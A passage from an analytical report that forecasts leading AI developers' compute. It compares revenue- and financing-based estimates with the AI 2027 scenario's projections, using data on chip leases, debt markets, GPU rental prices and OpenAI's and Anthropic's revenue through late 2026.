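| Part of those payments due even with the earliest exit | $6.3 billion | $9 billion to $16 billion |

The original headline figure of $45 billion therefore amounted to about $9 billion of expected spending in 2026, about $6 billion of it firm. The firm amount for 2027 is a range because Anthropic has not disclosed how the $3.1 billion a month is split between the two agreements.

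The right figure for a forecast depends on how likely either company is to end the deal. Both can, so Anthropic could lose compute it wants to keep. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models, and Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the deal's short term. Anthropic has its own reason to leave because it plans to replace its expensive short-term compute. The full payments seem a reasonable central estimate for the first half of 2027, because chips are scarce and replacements will take time. After that, a case without SpaceX is worth considering.

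Contracts can also grow. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg later identified the customer as Anthropic. Under the original May terms, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion, so a forecast based on those terms would have been about 25% too low.

### Counting a lease once

A forecaster can easily count leased chips twice by entering the $34.5 billion for Google's chips as outside finance (F). Anthropic never receives this money. It pays rent on the chips, and that rent is already part of its yearly compute spending.

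The resulting error is large. At the illustrative price of $12,500 per H100e-year, entering $34.5 billion as F would add 2.8 million H100e to Anthropic's compute for that year. Also entering the lease payments of about $8.2 billion would add 0.7 million, for a total of 3.4 million (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). A gigawatt of Google's chips provides only about 1 million H100e.

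The remedy is to count a lease only as rent, in the years when the developer uses the chips. F should include money that pays the developer's own bills, such as the proceeds of share sales or loans to the developer. The loan to the equipment company is not part of F, but it still matters when forecasting whether the capacity will exist, because without it there might be no chips to rent.

Under Anthropic's second arrangement with Broadcom, agreed in March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for chip rent. Here Broadcom does lend to Anthropic, so the notes count as F in the year when Anthropic uses them to pay rent. They should not also count as money available for other compute. Broadcom charges 9% annual interest and adds it to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.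 Anthropic's later repayments will reduce the revenue left for new compute without buying more chips.

### If lenders withdraw

Lenders became more cautious in autumn 2026, especially toward smaller companies. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported in September that CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to make large concessions to investors. In November the data center operator QTS cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Some investors wanted higher interest, and others already held a lot of QTS debt. QTS could still have borrowed more at a higher rate, but its owner, Blackstone, chose to borrow less.

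*Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), published by The Culled Criterion in the same month, summarizes Reuters reporting that banks were tightening terms even where large technology companies guaranteed repayment, and that some smaller cloud companies had shelved bond sales. This is more worrying for deals like Anthropic's. If guarantees no longer reassure lenders, Epoch AI's argument loses its main support.

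The Bank of England sees AI financing as a risk to the whole financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that these companies' total exposure is just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

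Circular financing can make a developer's sources of finance depend on one another, which a forecast would miss if it treated each source as independent. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, sells it cloud computing and guarantees rent on its data centers. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares, lose a large customer and have to pay some of the rent, all at once. It might then be less willing to guarantee Anthropic's next project.

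Higher borrowing costs alone would do limited damage. If interest on the $34.5 billion rose from 6% to 10%, the yearly payments would increase by about 11%. A refusal to lend would be much worse, because suppliers do not build chips and data centers that nobody pays for. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver capacity late or not at all without it.

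Most of that risk falls after 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or allow one side to cancel. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract will end if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027.

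A lending freeze in early 2027 would therefore probably have little effect on Anthropic's compute that year, apart from delays at sites still under construction, but the effect on later years could be severe. If all of the remaining $209.5 billion was due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 and none of it went ahead, Anthropic's committed spending in that period would average $53 billion a year instead of $117 billion. This is an extreme case, since some of those payments fall after 2030 and Anthropic could look for other suppliers. The recent trouble in debt markets justifies only a small reduction in the forecast for compute at the end of 2027, but a forecast for 2029 should include a case in which much of the conditional capacity never arrives.

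## What a dollar of compute buys

The last step of the bottom-up method is to divide a developer's compute budget by the price per H100e-year. OpenAI paid about $16,000 on average in 2025. Dean's tables imply a price of $7,500 for 2026, but rental prices rose that year.

### Buying, owning and renting

The cost of a chip can mean three different amounts. The purchase cost is a one-time payment for the chip and its share of the server and network. The cost of ownership spreads that payment over the chip's life and adds the building, power and interest. The rental price is what a cloud company charges for the chip, usually by the hour. It normally covers the cost of ownership plus a profit, but it also depends on demand for the chip.

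Dean puts the cost of an H100e at $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. Dean calls this the "total cost of ownership", but it covers only the purchase of computing hardware. Dean also forecasts that $400 billion will be spent on 11 million H100e in 2025, including data centers, which is about $36,000 each. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so the hardware costs about $6,250 a year, or $9,100 with the data center. The second figure is somewhat too high because buildings outlast chips, but neither includes electricity or interest.

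Anthropic's Broadcom-backed lease of Google chips gives a more recent figure. The chips and the interest on them cost about $8.2 billion a year for roughly 1 million H100e, or around $8,200 per H100e-year, excluding buildings and power.

A forecast based on a developer's annual rental budget should divide that budget by the annual rental price. A developer with $10 billion a year could rent 800,000 H100e at $12,500 each a year. Dividing the same budget by Dean's purchase cost of $25,000 would give only 400,000, because that method counts the full cost of each chip in a single year.

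### Chip type, contract length and scale

SemiAnalysis surveyed prices for three-year contracts in August 2025, and Epoch AI uses the results in its own estimates. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the GB300 as equal to the GB200 in 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | H100e per chip | Price per H100e-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | 1 | $11,400 |
| H200 | $1.60 | 1 | $14,000 |
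| GB200 | $3.30 | 2.53 | $11,400 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | 2.53 | $13,700 |

The GB200 cost the same per H100e as the H100, though it is a generation newer. Customers compare old and new chips, so rents on old chips adjust to reflect their performance. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but cost more because it has more and faster memory, which H100e does not measure.

Chips that cloud companies design themselves are often cheaper. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own than a GB200 of similar speed. Google DeepMind also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks its compute may cost less than $8,700 per H100e-year. By a rough calculation, Anthropic, which rents many Google and Amazon chips, spent about 30% less than OpenAI per unit of average compute stock in 2025, though an error in the estimate of Anthropic's stock could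 explain part of that gap.

Contract length matters too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026, divides the rental market into three segments:

- **Under three months:** This includes on-demand and spot capacity, which customers can get without a long commitment. Providers seldom change their posted on-demand prices, so the share of chips in use is a better sign of demand than the price.
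- **Three months to about three years:** Smaller AI companies rent here, as do large developers that need extra chips. One-year prices respond fastest to a shortage.
- **Four to five years:** AI developers dominate this segment and often take 50 or 100 megawatts at once. A 50-megawatt deal covers about 24,000 GB300 chips.

Providers usually discount long contracts because these contracts guarantee income and make borrowing easier. The discount can disappear in a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the data company Silicon Data, reported in April that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand compute because some customers were paying extra to secure future capacity.

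A large order can also raise the price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e. This comes to about $11.50 per chip-hour, or $39,400 per H100e-year. An August post by the Dwarkesh Podcast, using a figure of $900 million, put the price at roughly twice the spot rate. Large developers cannot easily use spot capacity because they need to secure their models and customers' data, and they need enough chips in one place to use them efficiently.

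### The prices implied by AI 2027

Dividing the leading developer's compute spending by its average compute gives a price per H100e-year, which Dean does not state. Dean gives two spending series, one in the section on compute use and one in the section on finances, and they imply different prices.

| Leading developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, H100e | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 10.75M |
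| Spending, compute-use section | $5.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| Implied price per H100e-year | $21,600 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,200 |
| Spending, finance section | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Implied price per H100e-year | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |

Dean assumes that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year. At rental prices, the H100 delivered twice as much computing per dollar as its predecessor, the A100, after 16 months, which Dean treats as unusually fast. The next chip, the B200, was expected to cost 1.3 times as much as the H100 for 2.5 times the performance, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. Dean assumes an improvement of only 1.2 times for 2027, because developers would compete harder for chips and push up prices. Two years at 1.5 and one at 1.2 average about 1.4.

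The finance series fits Dean's assumption that the price improves 1.4 times a year, because its price falls by a factor of about 1.37 a year from 2024 to 2027. In the compute-use series, the price falls by a factor of about 1.7 a year until 2026 and then rises by half. If the price started at $21,600 in 2024 and fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would be about $15,400 in 2025 and $11,000 in 2026. The compute-use series' $7,500 for 2026 is therefore much lower than Dean's assumption supports, and $10,000 to $11,000 better represents what AI 2027 expected.

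### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, almost exactly the figure in Dean's finance series. Its stock of compute grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100e that year. Dividing the spending by the midpoint, 1.06 million, gives a price of about $15,300 per H100e-year. If the stock grew at a constant percentage rate, it was below the midpoint for most of the year and averaged only 0.9 million, so the price was about $18,100. With a round average of 1 million, the price is about $16,000.

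For 2024, the same midpoint calculation gives an average of about 243,000 H100e and a price of $28,000. Dean's forecasts of average compute were therefore close in both years, but OpenAI seems to have paid nearly 30% more for that compute than the compute-use series implies.

However, the 2024 price of about $3.20 an hour looks too high. Epoch AI reports that one-year H100 rental prices fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Either OpenAI had more compute than its disclosed power suggests, or the bill included other services.

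Epoch AI's dollar-based check on OpenAI's compute shows the same problem. The spending-based estimate was only 6% below the power-based one for the end of 2025, but about a third above it for the end of 2024. The spending-based estimate's 90% ranges are wide, from 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e for 2025 and from 297,000 to 773,000 for 2024. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending-based estimate requires assumptions about prices and the timing of spending.

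The close match for 2025 is partly luck, given how wide the range is, but the implied price is plausible. If spending grew steadily by 2.4 times a year, it reached a rate of about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025. Dividing that by 1.74 million H100e gives $14,100 per H100e-year, or $1.61 an hour, which is about the top of the $1.30 to $1.60 range in SemiAnalysis's August survey.

### Rental prices through November 2026

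Rental prices fell until late 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports a 64% fall for the H100, from $8 an hour to as little as $2.85. It also cites Silicon Data's H100 index, which fell only 23% between September 2024 and June 2025, from $3.06 to $2.36.

The trend then reversed, and SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contract prices, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, customers were bidding $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, and companies had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

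Prices kept rising in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an October index of H100 transactions, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that in the three months to early December, the B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the index from Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, and from $5.52 to $6.62 in SemiAnalysis's index.

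The table converts these prices to H100e-years, counting a B200 as 2.5 H100e.

| Date | Measure | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100e-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | H100, Silicon Data index | $2.36 | $20,700 |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 | $14,900 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contracts | $2.35 | $20,600 |
| October 2026 | H100, transactions | $2.74 | $24,000 |
| October 2026 | H100, advertised prices | $3.53 | $30,900 |
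| December 2026 | B200, SemiAnalysis index | $6.62 | $23,200 |
| December 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $8.92 | $31,300 |

A forecaster should calculate growth within one index, since the indexes measure different things. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, for example, combines posted prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. Including contracts may explain why its B200 figure is lower than Ornn's. Even so, prices have now risen by more than the 30% to 40% that Epoch AI and the Dwarkesh Podcast reported for the first part of 2026. The H100 transaction price in October was about 60% above the one-year contract price a year earlier, although part of that gap comes from comparing two different indexes.

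There were a few signs of easing in late November. Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, close to what Google pays, as Anthropic handed back chips. This is weak evidence of a wider fall, because only one provider cut its price, and from an unusually high level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B200 rose to $9.52 and the B300 fell to $10.85 in the week to November 28. New US restrictions on Chinese customers' remote use of chips also freed some capacity. The head of General Compute, a small cloud company, told TechCrunch that perhaps 1 gigawatt would return to the market, which he considered too little to cause a serious glut. Ornn saw a single dip in on-demand prices, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand.

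### Why prices rose while chips improved

Better chips lower the cost of supplying an H100e, but in a shortage the rent depends on what customers will pay for existing chips. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as cheaper Blackwell computing became available. But demand for AI agents, open models, and image and video generation grew faster than chip supply. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, so most of the benefit went to the chips' owners rather than to renters.

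New servers also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory in early 2026 were four to five times those of a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had increased, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Large AI developers also left fewer chips for others by renewing contracts for their old chips instead of returning them. Cloud companies expected prices to rise and ordered hardware sooner, which used up more of the supply.

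Companies that rent chips can afford higher rents if each chip earns them more. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, fell. Cheaper tokens need not lower revenue per chip, because more efficient models and software let each chip produce more of them. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers roughly tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

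Dwarkesh Patel goes much further, arguing that an H100e that could do the work of a human software engineer would be worth over $250,000 a year at current wages, 15 times the spot price in August. Adding millions of engineers could make each one less valuable, but Patel doubts that this effect would be large, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run. Immigration has never added workers at anything like this scale or speed, though, so the $250,000 is more plausible as an upper limit than as a forecast.

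Patel also acknowledges that predictions of lasting scarcity have often failed. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that a group of metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and lost. Chip supply responds to high prices much more slowly than mining does, so rents are unlikely to start falling again soon, but they could by the end of this decade.

### Average and marginal prices

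A developer's average price rises more slowly than the market price because most of its compute comes from long contracts. Dylan Patel's figure of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt works out to about $8,300 to $12,500 per H100e-year for GB200 chips, far below the late-2026 rents in the table.

Suppose a developer pays $12,500 for long-term compute and $25,000 for short-term compute, and spends half its budget on each, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. A third of its compute is then short-term, and its average price is about $16,700. An average of $12,000 to $17,000 therefore seems reasonable for a leading developer in 2026. The middle of that range is almost twice the $7,500 in Dean's compute-use series.

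Dean's 2026 budget of $30 billion buys 4 million H100e at $7,500 each. At $15,000 each, it buys only 2 million, and the developer would need $60 billion to buy 4 million. Dean forecasts that compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, so a developer with half the expected compute would be about seven months behind the forecast.

Errors in the price trend matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. The table shows how much compute a developer gains if its budget triples every year.

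| Price per H100e-year | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 1.4 each year | 4.2× | 17.6× |
| Stays the same | 3× | 9× |
| Rises by a factor of 1.4 each year | 2.1× | 4.6× |

The first row uses Dean's assumption, and the last is close to the change in rents on new contracts in 2026. A developer's average price seems unlikely to rise that much in 2027, because its long contracts limit the increase. A constant price is a reasonable central case for 2027, and a fall by a factor of 1.4 is a reasonable optimistic case.

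A different price applies to money that a developer raises at short notice, because the developer has to buy whatever compute is available. An extra $10 billion a year would pay for 800,000 H100e at a long-term price of $12,500, but only about 420,000 at the October 2026 transaction price of $24,000.

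## Both methods applied to the same companies

AI 2027 contains a rough version of both methods, because Dean compares the cost of the leading developer's compute with a separate forecast of its revenue.

### The revenue check in AI 2027

The first two rows of the table are Dean's, and the last two follow from them.

| Leading developer in AI 2027 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
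| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue minus compute cost | −$2 billion | −$2 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Compute-to-revenue ratio | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The cost row comes from the top-down forecast. The developer's compute grows 3.4 times a year while compute becomes about 1.4 times cheaper, so spending grows about 2.4 times a year. The revenue row starts from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $4 billion in 2024. Dean expects revenue growth to slow only gradually, to 3.1 times in 2027, because AI agents would attract customers willing to pay high prices.

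On these figures, revenue overtakes the cost of compute in 2026. The developer would still need outside money, because it also has to pay for staff and other expenses. If compute made up 60% of its costs, roughly the proportion at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, its total costs in 2027 would be about $167 billion, $27 billion more than its revenue. Investors would probably cover a gap of that size for a company whose revenue triples every year. Anthropic raised more than twice that amount in May 2026.

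In Dean's other spending series, compute spending is $12.5 billion in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and about $120 billion in 2027. With these figures, revenue covers compute spending a year earlier, but the 2027 surplus is $20 billion instead of $40 billion.

### FutureSearch's path to $100 billion

Two years of data from one company are weak support for a forecast of $140 billion. Dean therefore also cites work by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write parts of AI 2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes how OpenAI's annualized revenue could grow from about $7 billion in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027.

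Part of the argument is that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in yearly revenue has fallen by about 40% per decade. According to Dean, growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever but would fit this trend.

The rest of the argument is a breakdown of where the money could come from:

| Source of annualized revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
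|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8× |
| Business tools that assist workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6× |
| Agents that do most of a job themselves | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125× |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3× |

Agents would supply two-thirds of the total. FutureSearch considered five kinds: personal assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers, software engineers and researchers. Their prices could be high because customers would otherwise pay employees to do the work. The whole path assumes AI keeps improving at its recent rate, so that agents become reliable enough for these jobs.

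This study describes what would have to happen for OpenAI to reach $100 billion, but doesn't forecast that it will. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* gives a separate FutureSearch forecast of OpenAI's revenue, apparently for 2027, with a median of $41 billion and a range of $11 billion to $70 billion. The path in AI 2027 was above the top of that range. The two are compatible because AI 2027 assumes very rapid progress in AI and forecasts whichever company leads. But FutureSearch's study supports Dean's revenue only if AI improves as fast as the scenario supposes.

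The revenue figures are also not quite consistent. If run-rate revenue passes $100 billion in the middle of 2027 while tripling every year, revenue for the whole year is about $105 billion, not $140 billion. In the scenario, the leader's run rate rises from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later, which would give about $33 billion for 2026, compared with $45 billion in the table. With the lower figures, revenue would fall short of Dean's $40 billion compute cost in 2026 and barely cover the $100 billion cost in 2027. The developer could still afford its compute, but it would depend much more on investors than it would with the table's figures.

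### Forecast and outcome in 2025 and 2026

The next table compares AI 2027 with what happened. Where Dean gives two figures for spending, it shows both.

| | 2025 forecast | 2025 outcome | 2026 forecast | 2026 latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) | $45 billion | $50–58 billion (Anthropic), about $36 billion (OpenAI) |
| Run-rate revenue | $18 billion at year-end | about $20 billion (OpenAI) | $38 billion in September | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
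| Compute spending | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) | $30 billion or $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI), at least $29 billion (Anthropic) |
| Average compute in use | 1M H100e | about 1M H100e (OpenAI) | 4M H100e | about 3.3M H100e (OpenAI) |
| Compute stock at year-end | 1.6M H100e | 1.74M H100e (OpenAI) | 5.6M H100e | 5.4–6.6M H100e (OpenAI) |

For 2025, the forecast was close on almost every measure. Only the lower of the two spending figures was clearly wrong.

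Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its total for the year will be about $50 billion if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, and $58 billion if it grows another 47%. The average compute figure for 2026 assumes that OpenAI spends its planned $50 billion at an average price of $15,000 per H100e-year.

OpenAI's year-end stock can be estimated from electrical power. Epoch AI reported in May that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. OpenAI had about 1.95 gigawatts a year earlier. If all the capacity it added held chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, its stock would be 5.4 to 6.6 million H100e. Spending gives a similar estimate. To average 3.3 million H100e over the year after starting with 1.74 million, OpenAI would have to finish with about 5.7 million, assuming steady percentage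 growth. That figure depends heavily on the assumed price. A price of $12,000 would imply a final stock of about 8.2 million, and $17,000 would imply only 4.6 million.

The leader's compute therefore looks close to the forecast for a second year. OpenAI is paying 25% or 67% more for it than Dean expected, depending on the series, mainly because compute did not get cheaper. Revenue was far ahead when measured by run rate, with Anthropic about 70% above the scenario, but only 10% to 30% ahead for the full year. The two measures differ because Dean's yearly total was higher than the scenario's run rates implied.

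This comparison also favors AI 2027 because it uses whichever company leads on each measure. In the scenario, one company has both the most revenue and the most compute. In 2026, Anthropic had the most revenue and OpenAI probably spent the most on compute. OpenAI's revenue of about $36 billion would be below the forecast, though above the $30 billion goal in a leaked document that Lee described in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. Anthropic's compute spending would be below the forecast unless it rose sharply in the fourth quarter.

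OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue is about 1.4 and Anthropic's is about 0.57, so Dean's 0.89 falls between them. The combined ratio is about 0.88, very close to Dean's, but it obscures the fact that the two companies pay for compute in very different ways.

### Most forecasters expected too little revenue

In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group guessed, with little evidence either way, that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Overall progress was at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, but a shortage of compute doesn't seem to explain the delay, since compute growth had mostly kept up.

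Valuation was behind the scenario. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that leading companies in the scenario had reached in June. Valuation matters for the bottom-up method because a company with a higher valuation can raise more money by selling the same fraction of its shares. The grading averaged revenue and valuation into one score of about 80%, which can make revenue look behind too. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that revenue alone was ahead and had pulled further ahead since February.

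The group's August grading raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It left out the compute predictions for late 2025, which the February grading had already covered, so it adds little evidence about compute.

Other forecasters did worse on revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project. They did much better on AI's test scores, according to AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

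Higher revenue forecasts are not always better. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may be too high. If Anthropic ends the year at $100 billion and OpenAI at about $65 billion, their total will be about $165 billion.

In June 2026, FutureSearch expected OpenAI's run rate to reach $42 billion by mid-2027. According to its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*, FutureSearch raised this forecast to about $65 billion in August, $92 billion in October and $95 billion in November. OpenAI's internal target was $62 billion. A bottom-up forecast made in June would have predicted less than half as much compute for OpenAI as one made in November, assuming the same compute-to-revenue ratio and the same price.

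The November median is very close to the $100 billion path that FutureSearch drew up for AI 2027. It also fits a hint from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2025 that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). But the forecast is uncertain, with a range of $64 billion to $145 billion. FutureSearch expects slow growth in consumer use, where ChatGPT has stayed at around 900 million weekly users, and strong competition for business customers.

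### The top-down forecast for the end of 2027

Dean forecasts that the leading developer will have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 15% to 20% of a total of 100 million. Dean also expects it to use about 10 gigawatts of power, enough for 18 million H100e at the forecast's 550 watts each.

OpenAI's own plan looks similar. Epoch AI reports that the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and uses 12 gigawatts as an example. To reach 12 gigawatts from 1.9 at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have to grow about 2.5 times a year, a little slower than in the previous two years, when its capacity tripled each year.

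However, the same number of gigawatts can mean different amounts of compute. The chips OpenAI was adding in late 2025 needed more power per H100e than Dean forecast. A GB200 uses about 830 watts per H100e, including its server and network but not the building's cooling. The table converts several forecasts at both efficiencies, about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt for the GB200 and about 1.8 million for Dean's forecast.

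| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Power | H100e at GB200 efficiency | H100e at Dean's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, Dean | 10 GW | 12M | 18M |
| OpenAI's plan, using Epoch AI's example | 12 GW | 14M | 22M |
| OpenAI, median from FutureSearch | 8.2 GW | 10M | 15M |
| Anthropic, Measured AI's projection | 9.5 GW | 11M | 17M |

The true figures are probably between the two columns, because by the end of 2027 many of the chips will be newer than the GB200 but developers will still be using older ones. OpenAI's plan therefore supports the lower half of Dean's range more strongly than the upper half, even though the plan's power exceeds Dean's 10 gigawatts.

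FutureSearch expects OpenAI to fall short of the plan because data centers take 18 to 36 months to build and many are late. About 40% of US data centers planned for 2026 have been delayed, and in some regions the wait for transformers, which connect a site to the power grid, has reached five years. OpenAI has also canceled sites in the UK, Norway and Ohio. Its largest operating site, in Abilene, Texas, will stop at about 1.2 gigawatts instead of 2.

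Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction that Parekh cites, projects that Anthropic's capacity will more than triple in 2026, from 1.4 gigawatts to 5, then nearly double in 2027 and pass 15 gigawatts in 2028. Two developers would then have roughly the compute that Dean forecast for the leader, or somewhat less.

### The bottom-up forecast for the same date

Suppose the developer with the most revenue ends 2026 with a run rate of $100 billion. This is a reasonable starting point for Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, which is roughly its run rate in mid-August. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, its revenue would have to grow about 29% a quarter. It grew 47% between the second quarter and the third.

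Suppose also that the developer spends 60% of its revenue on compute and pays $12,000 per H100e-year. If revenue triples during 2027, the calculation has three steps:

1. The run rate at the end of 2027 is 3 × $100 billion = $300 billion.
2. Compute spending is 0.6 × $300 billion = $180 billion a year.
3. Dividing by $12,000 gives 15 million H100e.

This is at the bottom of the top-down range. It also matches the last quarter of Dean's compute-use table, in which the leader spends $45 billion, a rate of $180 billion a year, on an average of 15 million H100e. The match is partly luck, since the inputs here are round numbers. But it shows that Dean's top-down forecast is financially plausible if revenue keeps tripling.

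If revenue instead grew tenfold to $1 trillion, it would pay for $600 billion of compute, or 50 million H100e. The table shows some cases in between and compares each with three possible world stocks: Dean's 100 million; 135 million, which is more likely given current sales; and 180 million, which assumes that yearly chip sales triple in both 2026 and 2027.

| Revenue growth in 2027 | Compute budget per year | Compute bought | Share of 100M | Share of 135M | Share of 180M |
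|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $120 billion | 10M H100e | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 3× | $180 billion | 15M H100e | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| 5× | $300 billion | 25M H100e | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 10× | $600 billion | 50M H100e | 50% | 37% | 28% |

The other inputs matter less than revenue growth. If revenue triples, a ratio of 0.5 gives 12.5 million H100e and a ratio of 0.7 gives 17.5 million. A price of $15,000 per H100e gives 12 million. Another $30 billion a year of outside money would buy 2.5 million more. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute, so some extra outside money is plausible.

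Tenfold growth from $100 billion is much less likely than tripling. Anthropic has grown that fast before, but from a far smaller base. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely even double it in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026, although growth may have slowed after the first quarter.

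OpenAI's own expectations are lower still, with tenfold revenue growth taking several years rather than one. In February it forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* that by September OpenAI projected a tenfold rise in revenue and $856 billion of compute spending through 2030.

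The cases between three and ten times a year are worth considering for a forecaster who gives weight to faster growth. In August, the AI Futures Project's members put their median for Anthropic's current growth rate at 5 to 7 times a year, which would give 25 to 35 million H100e if it lasted through 2027. If Anthropic's growth rate from the second quarter to the third continued for a year, its revenue would multiply by 4.6 and pay for 23 million H100e.

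### Which assumption causes each gap

If the world has 100 million H100e and revenue triples, the two methods differ by at most 5 million H100e. They differ at the top of the range because paying for a 20% share would take a compute budget of $240 billion and revenue of $400 billion, which means revenue would have to quadruple rather than triple.

With tenfold revenue and the same world stock, bottom-up compute exceeds the top-down range by 30 to 35 million H100e. Revenue growth causes this gap because it gives the developer enough money for half of the world's compute, while Dean's forecast assigns it no more than a fifth. OpenAI has 20% in Dean's list of users. Taking everything from smaller users in the US and the rest of the world, who have 11% each, would bring it to 42%. The other 8% needed to reach half would have to come from Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic or China. Many of those owners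 have their own uses for the chips, and a developer that tried to buy so much would probably pay far more than $12,000.

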